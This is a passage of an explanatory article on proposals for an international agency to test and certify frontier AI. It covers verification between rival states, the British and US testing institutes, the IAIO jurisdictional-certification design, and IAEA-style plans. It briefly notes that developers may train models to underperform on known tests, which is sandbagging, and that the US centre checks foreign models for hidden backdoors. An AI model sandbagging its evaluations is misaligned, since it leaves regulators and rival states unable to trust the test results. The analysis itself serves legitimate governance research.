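# Proposals for an international agency to evaluate and certify frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

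## What such an agency would do, and who tests frontier models today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, those able to pose risks to public safety. Since May 2023, researchers, AI companies and heads of government have published designs for an international agency that would test these models on behalf of many states, or certify the companies that build them or the governments that regulate them. As of December 2026, nobody has set up such an agency.

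A hypothetical case shows the problem that the agency's designers want to solve. State A announces that its newest model gives a novice no useful help in making a pathogen, and therefore falls below the level that both A and its rival, state B, regard as dangerous. B's officials have only A's word and perhaps a summary of results from A's own scientists. They could check the claim by running the model themselves, but A will not hand over the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), because anyone who has them can copy the model, search it for weaknesses or use it. B would refuse the same request from A. B also will not share its test questions, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to do badly on them. B must therefore decide whether to believe A, and if it does not, it has a reason to speed up its own programme.

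Such doubt could feed an "AI arms race", according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists. The Board adds that openness does not easily resolve the doubt, because even basic facts, such as where a state keeps its chips or how much computing power it has, can reveal other strategic secrets.

### Evaluation, certification and verification

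An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do under stated conditions. A certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a named object meets a published standard. Verification is checking that a party has done what it agreed to do, without relying on that party's word. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses "verification" more broadly to mean one party's ability to attest to another's actions, and it includes test results among the things a party might want attested.

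Evaluation, certification and verification can each happen without the other two. If scientists at A's own institute ask A's model several hundred virology questions and record its score, they have evaluated it, but they haven't certified anything, and B has to take their word for the result. If an authorised body reads the developer's written procedures for protecting the weights from theft, finds that they meet a published standard and issues a certificate, it has certified the procedures without evaluating the model. It hasn't verified anything either if it took the documents at face value. If A and B have agreed to limit the size of their training runs, and B's inspectors count the chips and read the power meters at A's data centre, they verify A's promise, but they issue no certificate and learn nothing about the model's knowledge of virology.

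The object of certification can be a model, a developer, a facility such as a data centre, or a jurisdiction, which here means a state's laws and its regulator.

B would need all three activities to believe A's announcement. Someone has to test the model for the ability in question. B has to accept both the standard and the body that applies it. And someone has to check that the tested model is the one A actually runs, and that A has no stronger version elsewhere.

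The "dangerous level" in the example is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a rule starts to apply. A rule can also start at a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Computation is a cruder guide to danger, but outsiders can measure it much more easily. The Board points out that frontier training takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, and that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Many properties of a model, by contrast, are difficult even for its developer to verify.

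The Board describes some ways for A and B to test a model without handing anything over. One is confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips. A supplies its model, B supplies its questions, both sides read the code that will run the test, and the chip releases only the final score. The Board doubts that this would withstand every attack a state could mount. Another option is a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard jointly. A third, more ambitious option is new chip hardware that could attest to any property of a computation while keeping its contents secret.

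If the most ambitious of these devices worked, rivals could check each other with much less help from a third party and might not need an agency at all. The Board finds the approach most attractive where the parties cannot find an auditor they all trust. But experts disagree about what it would take, with some estimating two years and tens of millions of dollars and others calling it impossible. Until they agree, a state that wants assurance about a rival's model will probably need people it trusts to have access to the model, and an agency is one way to provide them.

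### Who tests frontier models now

Governments already test frontier models, each through its own national testing institute. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute and a US centre in the Department of Commerce.

The British institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes its work as researching the capabilities and effects of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. It tests the most powerful models before their developers release them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In its research and development plans, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a sum meant to maintain current operations. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious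 plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, HM Treasury promised an additional £120 million, half of the four-year allocation, without specifying a period.

The US centre is smaller and has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its current name, given on the official page of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

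NIST tasks the centre with making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses adversaries' AI systems, including whether they may contain hidden backdoors. It represents the United States abroad, with instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". On one reading, those instructions require the main American testing body to resist an international agency with power over American models.

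The centre's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British figure, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), set out a request to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in the 2027 fiscal year. Congress had not yet settled the budget at the time. Even $28.0 million would be only about a third of the British institute's budget before its October increase.

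Besides its money problems, the centre has lost two directors since April 2026. The first lost the job within days of starting, and the replacement resigned after a few months; the head of NIST is now also acting director. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim about the White House rests on two unnamed former officials, but it fits an October report by the news site The Information. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed that report, which described a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. Some critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more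 funding.

The arrangement also gives other governments no good way to tell whether a score is right. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A government in B's position would have a score from a rival's own institute, but it could not see the testing framework, and the testers would be in growing contact with the rival's political leadership. The scientists may be excellent and their score may be right, but B could not easily confirm either.

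Access is the other limit on national testing. Both institutes depend mostly on the consent of developers, who decide what to show and when. Private evaluation firms do too, and the Associated Press notes that the large companies can limit these firms' access or forgo their evaluations altogether. Testers do not need consent for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The US centre was able to assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open-weight model in June 2026, without asking Beijing. So a state can already examine a rival's open-weight models, but not the closed models that A and B would quarrel over.

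No international body tests or certifies frontier models. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models, but it regulates only one market. The national institutes cooperate through a network, which has no authority to certify models.

### The designs, and four questions to put to them

The main proposals, in order of date, are these:

- May 2023: leaders of OpenAI sketch an agency for the most advanced AI on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons.
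- July 2023: Lewis Ho and colleagues publish *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which sorts the possible functions of such bodies into four institutional models.
- August 2023: Robert Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions.
- November 2023: Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a treaty with a global cap on the computation used to train a model. Other treaty proposals make testing a condition of further development.
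- November 2024: the national testing institutes hold the first meeting of their network.
- 2025: Haydn Belfield works out an International AI Agency, again on the pattern of the IAEA.
- September 2026: 22 leaders call for an institution under the United Nations.

Much of this work draws analogies with existing bodies. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Ho (2023) found several such parallels in the public discussion, including the International Civil Aviation Organization.

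The list is drawn from a much larger set of proposals, most of which have little to do with testing. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), sorts the proposals into seven models by function: building scientific consensus; building political consensus and setting norms; coordinating policy and regulation; enforcing standards or restrictions; stabilisation and emergency response; joint international research; and distributing the benefits of AI.

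Only some of these functions require an evaluator. A scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change can summarise test results from elsewhere without running its own tests, and a forum for agreeing norms has little need to test models. A body that shares out the benefits of AI might test a model before passing it to poorer countries, or might simply pay for access. Regulators who want to coordinate can agree to accept one another's results. A joint research laboratory would test the models it built, but its members would learn little from those tests about models built elsewhere.

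Enforcement requires the most checking, because an agency cannot punish a breach it cannot detect. Whether it needs to test models depends on the rule. Someone has to measure ability if a treaty forbids models above a certain level of ability, but inspectors can enforce a limit on the size of training runs by counting chips, without testing the model. A proposed agency's name, or the existing body it copies, is therefore a poor guide to whether it would evaluate anything.

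The agency's mandate is the set of powers it has. These might be limited to publishing findings, or might extend to issuing certificates, entering data centres and forbidding a training run. An agency that could only publish might tell B that A's model had failed the pathogen test, but the two governments would have to decide what to do about it.

Another question is who should be a member. Few states are home to a frontier developer, and a group of only those states could probably agree on tests sooner than the whole United Nations could. But the other states face many of the same risks and would have little reason to accept the group's findings. Companies own the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them, but a company with a vote would help judge its own models.

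Evaluation plays a different role in different designs. An agency could run its own tests, accept results from national institutes, or examine regulators without testing any models itself. A bad result could lead to a warning, the loss of a certificate or a halt to the project. Heavier consequences give developers more reason to make a model look less capable than it is, so the tests have to be better.

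The last question is how the agency would treat rival states such as A and B. A designer has to settle whether B's nationals may inspect A's laboratories, what the inspectors may take away, and what happens if A refuses them entry. A government that believes it is ahead may also decline to join because it sees membership as giving up its lead. If it stays out, its rival has less reason to accept limits of its own.

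## The International AI Organization: certifying jurisdictions, 2023

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, published by Trager, Harack and colleagues on 29 August 2023, sets out a detailed design for an agency that would examine governments rather than AI laboratories. This International AI Organization (IAIO) would practise jurisdictional certification, leaving each state's own regulator to oversee companies and their models. Most of the paper's twelve authors worked at universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft.

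"International Governance of Civilian AI" warns of a race to the bottom among states. A government that thinks lax rules will help its AI companies has a reason to keep them lax, and competing governments then have a reason to do the same. Common minimum rules would remove the advantage, and the paper argues that several parties have their own reasons to want them. States with leading companies want to keep selling abroad, while other states want better access to the technology. Companies that already face strict regulation want their foreign competitors to face it too. The same motive may have led American industry to support the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals.

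### What the organisation would certify

States would first have to agree on minimum standards. Trager and colleagues look for agreement on threats to public safety, where they think states' interests are most closely aligned. They expect governments to keep differing on other issues, such as privacy, and the standards would leave room for this.

The standards would cover data centres, AI companies and regulators. Each member state would write them into law, and its own regulator would license the companies and make sure their models are tested. The IAIO's auditors would then check that the state's legislature had adopted the standards and that its regulator could reliably enforce them.

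As an illustration, the authors sketch standards that would require three licences:

- A licence for each frontier model that takes more than a set amount of computation to train, for example 10^24 FLOP. The developer tells the regulator in advance about the training procedure, the data and the hardware. The developer or a third party evaluates the risks. The regulator has the technical means to check that the project ran on the declared hardware, and it controls the model's release, including protection against theft of the weights.
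- A licence for each company that trains models above a certain amount of computation. The company has to show that its systems are secure, that it follows guidance on sharing models and that it has complied with the rules in the past.
- A licence for each data centre, and its operator, above a certain capacity, for example 1,000 data-centre-quality chips. Operators may not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects. They account for the chips they buy, guard against cyberattack, and report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes.

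Under this arrangement, the developer or a third party would test the model, the home regulator would oversee the developer, and the IAIO would oversee the regulator, so the IAIO would not need to test models itself.

The example threshold of 10^24 FLOP was already low when it appeared. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives a figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. That is twenty times the example. He writes that 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the example, has emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny. A licensing threshold of 10^24 FLOP would now cover many models that nobody regards as frontier models.

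Trager and colleagues expected to revise the threshold, but there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Belfield describes a threshold that rises over time, so that it affects only a small number of the largest systems. Trager and colleagues point out that better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. If a dangerous skill in virology first appeared at 10^26 FLOP and better methods later reduced that to 10^25, a threshold that had risen with the largest models would miss a model trained at the lower figure.

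The 1,000-chip limit is also out of date because newer chips are faster. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 1,000 of them need about a month to perform 10^24 operations and about 19 months to match GPT-4's total. With chips five times as fast, matching GPT-4's total takes less than four months. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators might do better to measure a data centre's total operations per second. They also propose that regulators watch for developers who split a training run among several sites that each fall below the limit.

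The design assumes that the regulators exist. The 2023 proposal predicted that states would probably adopt regimes combining licences, or something close to them, with liability for harm. The United States has not done so at federal level. Its testing centre still works through voluntary agreements, and an IAIO that opened today would have no federal licensing system to certify there.

Smaller states are not much closer either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 127 prohibitions on AI in its sample. They are concentrated in manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice, where older law already forbids the conduct. A ban on models above some level of skill in making pathogens would prohibit a capability, which only a handful of the jurisdictions do.

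### Trade as the penalty

The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. Trager and colleagues instead rely on conditional market access, under which companies may trade certain products or inputs only with certified parties. Each member would refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified state. Members could also withhold exports, especially specialised chips. A certificate would probably be necessary to receive these exports but not sufficient, since governments also restrict chip exports for other reasons.

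Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, describes a basic and a strong version of the proposal. In the basic version, each member decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified states. In the strong version, a state must write the restrictions into its law before the IAIO will certify it.

The strong version is meant to solve a free-rider problem. If one of eleven members let its regulator decay and lost its certificate, the basic version would leave each of the other ten wanting the rest to stop buying from the offender while continuing to buy itself, and perhaps none would stop. Under the strong version, all ten already have statutes that cut off the trade once the certificate lapses. To keep buying, a member would have to repeal its statute and give up its own certificate, or persuade the others to change the rules. Harack observes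 that states would need collective action to avoid enforcement.

Some evidence suggests that such links to trade help. Trager and colleagues cite a study of international treaties, which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended economic and social effects. They add that some maritime rules already require states to write enforcement into domestic law, and that this has worked well.

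The paper also warns that founding members would need more political will to launch the strong version, and that a key state's exit might set off a cascade that reduced the agreement to the basic version or ended it. Suppose the offender among the eleven supplies half of the others' AI. The other ten are now required by statute to cut off their largest supplier. One of them decides that the loss is too great, repeals its statute and loses its certificate. The remaining nine must then cut off two trading partners, which makes another repeal more likely. In the paper's view, only a small number of markets are big enough to start such a cascade. But these are presumably the markets whose models matter most, so the threat of being cut off puts much more pressure on small states than on the United States and China.

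#### A scanner with a foreign model inside

Suppose a company in U, an uncertified state, trains a language model. A manufacturer in V, a certified state, builds the model into a scanner that drafts reports for radiologists, then offers the scanner to hospitals in W, which is also certified.

W's import law requires the manufacturer to declare where each AI system in the scanner's supply chain comes from. If the manufacturer answers truthfully, W refuses the scanner. The manufacturer must then either replace the model with one from a certified state and retest the scanner, or give up the market. The IAIO's auditors will also want to know how V's regulator missed U's model, which V's own law should have kept out under the strong version. The developer in U has lost a customer and will lose others. This gives it a reason to press its government to seek a certificate, which is the ban's intended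 effect.

The manufacturer might also lie. If U's developer has published the weights, the manufacturer can download them, train the model a little further and call the result its own. An inspector in W could not detect this by looking at the scanner. Trager and colleagues compare the problem to the timber trade, where certified and uncertified wood look alike. The Forest Stewardship Council therefore uses chain-of-custody certification, which follows the wood through each company that handles it. Trager and colleagues add that developers can mark digital files to show who owns them and whether anyone has tampered with them. But a timber auditor can compare the wood a mill bought with the wood it sold, whereas copying a model creates no shortage for an auditor to find.

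The import rule may also cover more than Trager and colleagues would want. Their list of members' duties applies it to any AI "involved in product development". Taken literally, W would have to refuse a car with no AI in it if engineers in V had used U's coding assistant to write the braking software. A narrower rule would be easier to apply, but it would let U's developers earn money from every product their model helped to design. Trager and colleagues concede that states find software harder to control than physical goods, and they expect that export-control frameworks will have to evolve.

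#### Whether trade law would allow it

In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions are compatible with international trade law, at least at first sight. The main agreements on goods and services allow measures that protect life, health or safety, as long as a state does not use them for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The agreements also let a state take any action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade relies heavily on international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

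A restriction might still have to pass a "necessity test" at the World Trade Organization. Panels weigh the importance of the public interest at stake, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The authors think public safety is clearly an important interest, and that its importance helps justify the severity of the restriction. They admit that the measure's contribution and the available alternatives depend on the details of the controls, but they expect effective controls to pass.

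W would probably find it hardest to show that it has no less restrictive alternative to a general ban on U's models. If U's developer offers its model for testing and the model proves harmless, W could admit that model and keep the ban on the others. To exclude it anyway, W would have to explain why it needs to keep out a safe product because of where it was trained. It could fall back on the security exception, but that argument is stronger for a model with dangerous skills in virology than for a car. The paper says only that the exceptions can "arguably" cover the way a product was made as well as the product itself, and that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all. If a few friendly governments founded the IAIO, other states could also dispute that its standards were international.

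### What the scheme borrows from aviation, shipping and banking

The best evidence in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that jurisdictional certification can work comes from three existing bodies. The nearest parallel is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards and audits each state's system for overseeing its airlines and airports. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*, its auditors assess whether a state has effectively and consistently implemented eight critical elements of safety oversight, including legislation, qualified technical staff, licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety concerns.

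ICAO publishes its findings and leaves the consequences to governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessments of whether foreign states meet ICAO's standards. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, these assessments cover a country's ability to meet the standards, not that of individual airlines. China also relies on ICAO's standards, and recognises a foreign flight crew's licences only if the issuing state required at least ICAO's minimum, according to Trager and colleagues.

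Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can prohibit a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States, but the ordinary penalty is milder. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines that already fly to the United States may continue at their current level under closer surveillance, but may not expand. Airlines that do not yet fly there may not start unless they lease aircraft and crew from a properly supervised carrier. An IAIO that shut out every product containing an uncertified state's AI would therefore punish failure much more harshly than the FAA programme it is modelled on, and its auditors would face more pressure not to fail important states.

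The American assessments seem to have changed behaviour. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA said that two-thirds of the aviation authorities in its initial assessments had deficiencies, and that 90% of countries with a rating now meet the standards. The FAA offers this as broad evidence that the programme works, but the two figures cover different sets of countries. The FAA removes inactive countries from its list, and it gives a first rating only after an airline has applied to serve the United States or to share flight codes with an American carrier. The 90% figure therefore describes countries that had a reason to pass, which was access to the American market. The IAIO proposal relies on the same kind of incentive, but the figures are weak evidence of how a state that can do without the market would behave.

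In the same policy statement, the FAA cut the time it keeps inactive countries on its list from four years to two, because it found that a rating was no longer reliable after two years without regular safety contact between the two authorities. ICAO has also moved to a "continuous monitoring approach", which had been running for ten years by the time of its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, covering 2022 to 2024. An AI regulator's competence could go out of date sooner, because the systems it oversees change much faster than aircraft do.

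The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits its member states but, like ICAO, has no enforcement powers of its own. Trager and colleagues explain that other states can detain ships from a non-compliant state or deny them entry to their ports. A ship from a compliant state may also face expensive inspections and delays if it has dealt with a non-compliant state's ports. The IAIO's supply-chain rule has the same effect on third parties, since the manufacturer in V suffers for having dealt with U.

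The idea of testing results as well as laws comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors check whether a country's system achieves 11 "immediate outcomes", so a government can't pass just by enacting a model statute. Countries with weak measures can be placed on a "grey" or a "black" list. Some leave fairly quickly, while others stay listed for a very long time. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) records that in June 2026 the FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia, which had dealt with their deficiencies. Iran and North Korea remained on the black list.

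The FATF's usual sanction is also milder than the IAIO's. The FATF does not call for enhanced checks on grey-listed countries, and its standards do not envisage banks cutting off entire classes of customers. An AI regime could take a similarly graduated approach, publishing a warning and setting a deadline before any ban. Trager and colleagues mention the FATF's two lists, but in their own outline states are either certified or uncertified.

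*International Governance of Civilian AI* cites the records of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as encouraging. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither pair of figures isolates the organisation's effect. Aircraft and navigation also improved greatly after 1944, and the paper acknowledges that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess. The figures do show that most states will accept outside judgement of their regulators when trade or travel depends on it.

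### Who would run it, and what its staff would learn

Trager and colleagues leave the IAIO's legal form open. The IAIO could be a UN organisation like ICAO, which would help its legitimacy. But the permanent members of the Security Council want somewhat different things from AI regulation, and their conflicts could interfere with the IAIO's work. Trager and colleagues contrast this with nuclear power, where the states that had the bomb shared an interest in keeping it from others.

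The IAIO could also be an independent non-profit organisation, which is how the paper's outline of the regime describes it. The model is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which runs the internet's domain name system. ICANN works well in practice, but critics say it lacks legitimate oversight, and some governments would like more influence over it. The paper also considers a public-private partnership like Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which gives seats on its governing body to companies and non-governmental organisations as well as governments. Neither ICANN nor the International Organization for Standardization was created by treaty, and according to the paper, the IAIO could also be set up without one.

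The paper models the IAIO's board on that of the IAEA, which guarantees seats to the ten states that the previous board judges most advanced in atomic technology. The IAIO could likewise reserve seats for the leading AI states and reassign them as other states caught up. Without this influence, the leading states might not join. The paper also calls for the board to include other states, technical experts and civil society. Leading states would still help govern the organisation that decides whether to certify them.

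The proposal calls for a global summit to start the process and for agreement on the regime's structure within six months. It cites the Chicago Convention of 1944, which founded ICAO, as a precedent because 52 governments negotiated it in about a month. A smaller group could also begin alone. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the design by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with "just a few major players", whose trade policies would give others a reason to join.

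#### Monitoring as a service

Many states that want a certificate could not afford a regulator able to oversee frontier developers. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies directly for any state that asks. Its staff would do the technical work, and the state would keep the power to impose penalties. The state would avoid the cost of building an agency and updating it whenever the standards changed. It also would not need to hold as much sensitive data, which would help governments with weak cybersecurity.

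The proposal describes this participation as "at low cost" but does not settle whether states would pay for the service or receive it free. A fee would exclude some of the states the service is meant for. If the service were free, richer members would have to fund it, and some governments might never build their own regulator.

A country that used the service could offer its trading partners an outside assessment. The paper quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to the company that inspects a lift: people would have less faith in the inspection if the building's owner had done it. The comparison is awkward for the rest of the scheme, though, because states with frontier developers would inspect those developers themselves.

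#### Keeping secrets at home

Trager and colleagues would leave the inspection of AI companies to each company's home regulator because they think international oversight could leak secrets. Inspectors might learn about algorithms, data techniques or training settings, either through their duties or by snooping, and thieves might target the files that regulators keep. Scholars believe that some states used the IAEA to acquire nuclear know-how, and a state behind in AI could try something similar. Trager and colleagues think leaks would be likely if international staff examined the most advanced companies closely enough to judge safety. Their proposal therefore makes the home regulator a "firewall" that inspects the companies, while the IAIO examines the regulator.

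Setting the standards might still reveal some secrets. Suppose a company in A discovers a method that trains models with a tenth of the computation. The compute threshold should then be lowered, but if A tells the IAIO why, its rivals may learn of the discovery too. Regulators could partly solve this by estimating efficiency from a model's training computation and test scores, without learning the method. Alternatively, A could recommend a lower threshold without giving the reason, but other members would be less inclined to adopt it.

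For information that A is willing to share with a few people, Trager and colleagues point to the procedures the IAEA adopted for handling national intelligence after secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq. The agency limited access to small numbers of staff, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished breaches. States could also brief the director general in private. Trager and colleagues expect such procedures to help without fully solving the problem. They also think that many useful tests reveal little sensitive information. For instance, an evaluator doesn't need to know much about how a developer trained a model to check whether it will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack.

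### Military models, unreleased models and the home regulator

Later writers have doubted that states will create a body like this soon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes the IAIO but reports that some researchers think new agreements or institutions will not be feasible in the near future. These researchers would rather strengthen the "regime complex", the existing mix of UN bodies, summits, standards organisations and safety institutes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also raises the possibility that overlapping institutions will govern AI instead of a single central one. Trager and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They expected several regimes to overlap, and they suggested that the IAIO could avoid some political obstacles by starting with a small group of states and no treaty, but three years later no group has done this.

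Outsiders have begun to grade jurisdictions without such an organisation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts them into tiers. One of its measures covers the mutual recognition of certificates and cross-border enforcement, including whether market-access arrangements extend to foreign AI services. The grades for that measure come from public searches, so they can reflect the rules and agreements a government has announced, but hardly how competent its inspectors are. A country also loses no trade because of a poor grade.

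The IAIO proposed by Trager and colleagues would not cover AI systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They argue that private companies lead the field. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They also expect arms control to be slow and don't want civilian rules to wait for it. Civilian regulation would still have some influence on armed forces, which buy from the same suppliers, and it would give states practice in monitoring.

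These are good reasons to begin with civilian AI, but excluding military AI leaves a large gap in the assurance that B wants, since A's military programme may be what B fears most. A could also take a project out of the regime by putting it under the defence ministry, even if it used the same chips and much the same model, because "civilian" depends on who directs the work and for what purpose. The paper suggests that the IAIO could track the location and ownership of AI chips, which might at least show B that a large number had moved out of the civilian sector.

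No customs officer or buyer in an importing state will come across a model that its developer uses only in-house. The proposal does cover such models: developers need a licence before training starts, data centres must report the training run, and the import rule extends to AI that helped to develop a product. It regulates development as well as release because someone could steal or misuse a model that its owner never meant to publish. But all of these checks depend on the home regulator. If it misses the model or agrees to keep quiet about it, importing states are unlikely to notice.

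The technical checks that might expose a hidden training run are not ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international compute proposals it reviews depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run complied with the rules. The IAIO's model licence depends on a similar capability, because it requires regulators to be able to check which hardware a project used.

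So B has to trust A's regulator. Suppose that regulator licenses A's new model and reports that the model gives a novice no useful help with pathogens. Because the IAIO has certified the regulator as competent, B knows that A has suitable laws, trained staff and a working inspection system. But B still doesn't know whether the regulator told the truth about this model.

The aviation precedent gives little assurance that certification would catch a regulator that shades its findings because its government wants to win the AI race. The FAA fails countries for missing laws, too little expertise, untrained staff, poor guidance for inspectors, and inadequate records and surveillance, which are all failures of capacity. A capable but dishonest regulator would have none of them. Aviation authorities also have less reason to shade their findings, since their own citizens are aboard the planes, while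 a government that hides a dangerous ability in its best model may believe that it is protecting its citizens.

Trager and colleagues offer partial remedies. B could run its own assessments of A's regulator, as the FAA does abroad. Certified states could also make direct monitoring of companies by the IAIO a condition of trade, which would expose A's developers to international inspection. They expect this option to be controversial, because it would apply one state's rules inside another and might make the ordinary certificate less attractive. It would also bring foreign inspectors back into the labs, with the risk of leaks that the firewall is meant to prevent.

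## An atomic energy agency for AI: from OpenAI's sketch to a staged plan

Other proposals would send international inspectors into AI laboratories, which the IAIO was designed to avoid. Their model is the IAEA, whose own staff inspect nuclear facilities. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea soon after OpenAI's leaders proposed it in 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The 22 leaders who called for a UN institution in September 2026 also cite the IAEA.

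### How the IAEA checks a state

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a dual mandate. Its statute, which Belfield quotes, requires it to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure as far as it can that nobody uses its help for a military purpose.

Verification starts with what a state declares. According to Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), a facility must count and measure all the nuclear material it holds and report its type, quantity, location and form, and any changes since the last report. Inspectors then visit and collect their own data. Suppose a fuel plant declares 500 kg of enriched uranium in January, receives 200 kg during the year and ships 300 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If inspectors find only 385 kg, and measurement error can't account for the gap, the state has to explain where the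 other 15 kg went.

The agency's analysts also use news reports, trade data, scientific articles and information that states volunteer about each other. They reach a conclusion about each state about once a year. Krawec thinks the system works because the analysts compare these sources, so a false declaration has to agree with everything else the agency knows to go undetected.

Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA inspects, weighs the evidence and can report a state to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, and governments decide what happens after a report.

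Its powers also grew slowly. The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Article III of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. States did not agree on the model text for today's inspections until the early 1970s. When Belfield wrote in 2024, 178 of the UN's 193 members belonged to the agency.

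Admirers of the IAEA want to copy different parts of it. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, names access and credibility as essential. Access means the agency would know where the biggest data centres are, could inspect them, and could audit the AI systems inside against a set of standards. Credibility means that almost everyone trusts the agency to be expert and to care only about the facts. Belfield thinks the dual mandate matters too, because it gives states without frontier developers a reason to join.

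### What OpenAI has proposed

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) is a short essay by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's founders. By "superintelligence" they mean future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. They propose an international authority to oversee any effort above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely a developer deploys a system, and set the level of security around it.

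The power to restrict deployment goes well beyond the IAEA's powers. Altman and his co-authors also suggest that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, with the new organisation backing the agreement. They expect companies to adopt some of the agency's likely requirements voluntarily at first, and individual countries to impose them later. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would face no licences or audits, and each country would still decide what an AI may say.

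The essay does not specify the members, who would set the threshold, or what would happen to a country that turned the inspectors away. Critics attacked the idea through 2023, and Belfield regrets that nobody had yet given them a substantive version to criticize.

In May 2024, Altman argued that an international agency would be more flexible than national legislation, according to Business Insider. At the AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, he said that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI". He wanted such a body to be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026).

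On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led global body that might include China. He said it could resemble the IAEA, and that one way to build it would be to connect the US testing centre with other countries' AI safety institutes. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) also reports that White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

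OpenAI's own documents from the following weeks give several different accounts of what such a body would do:

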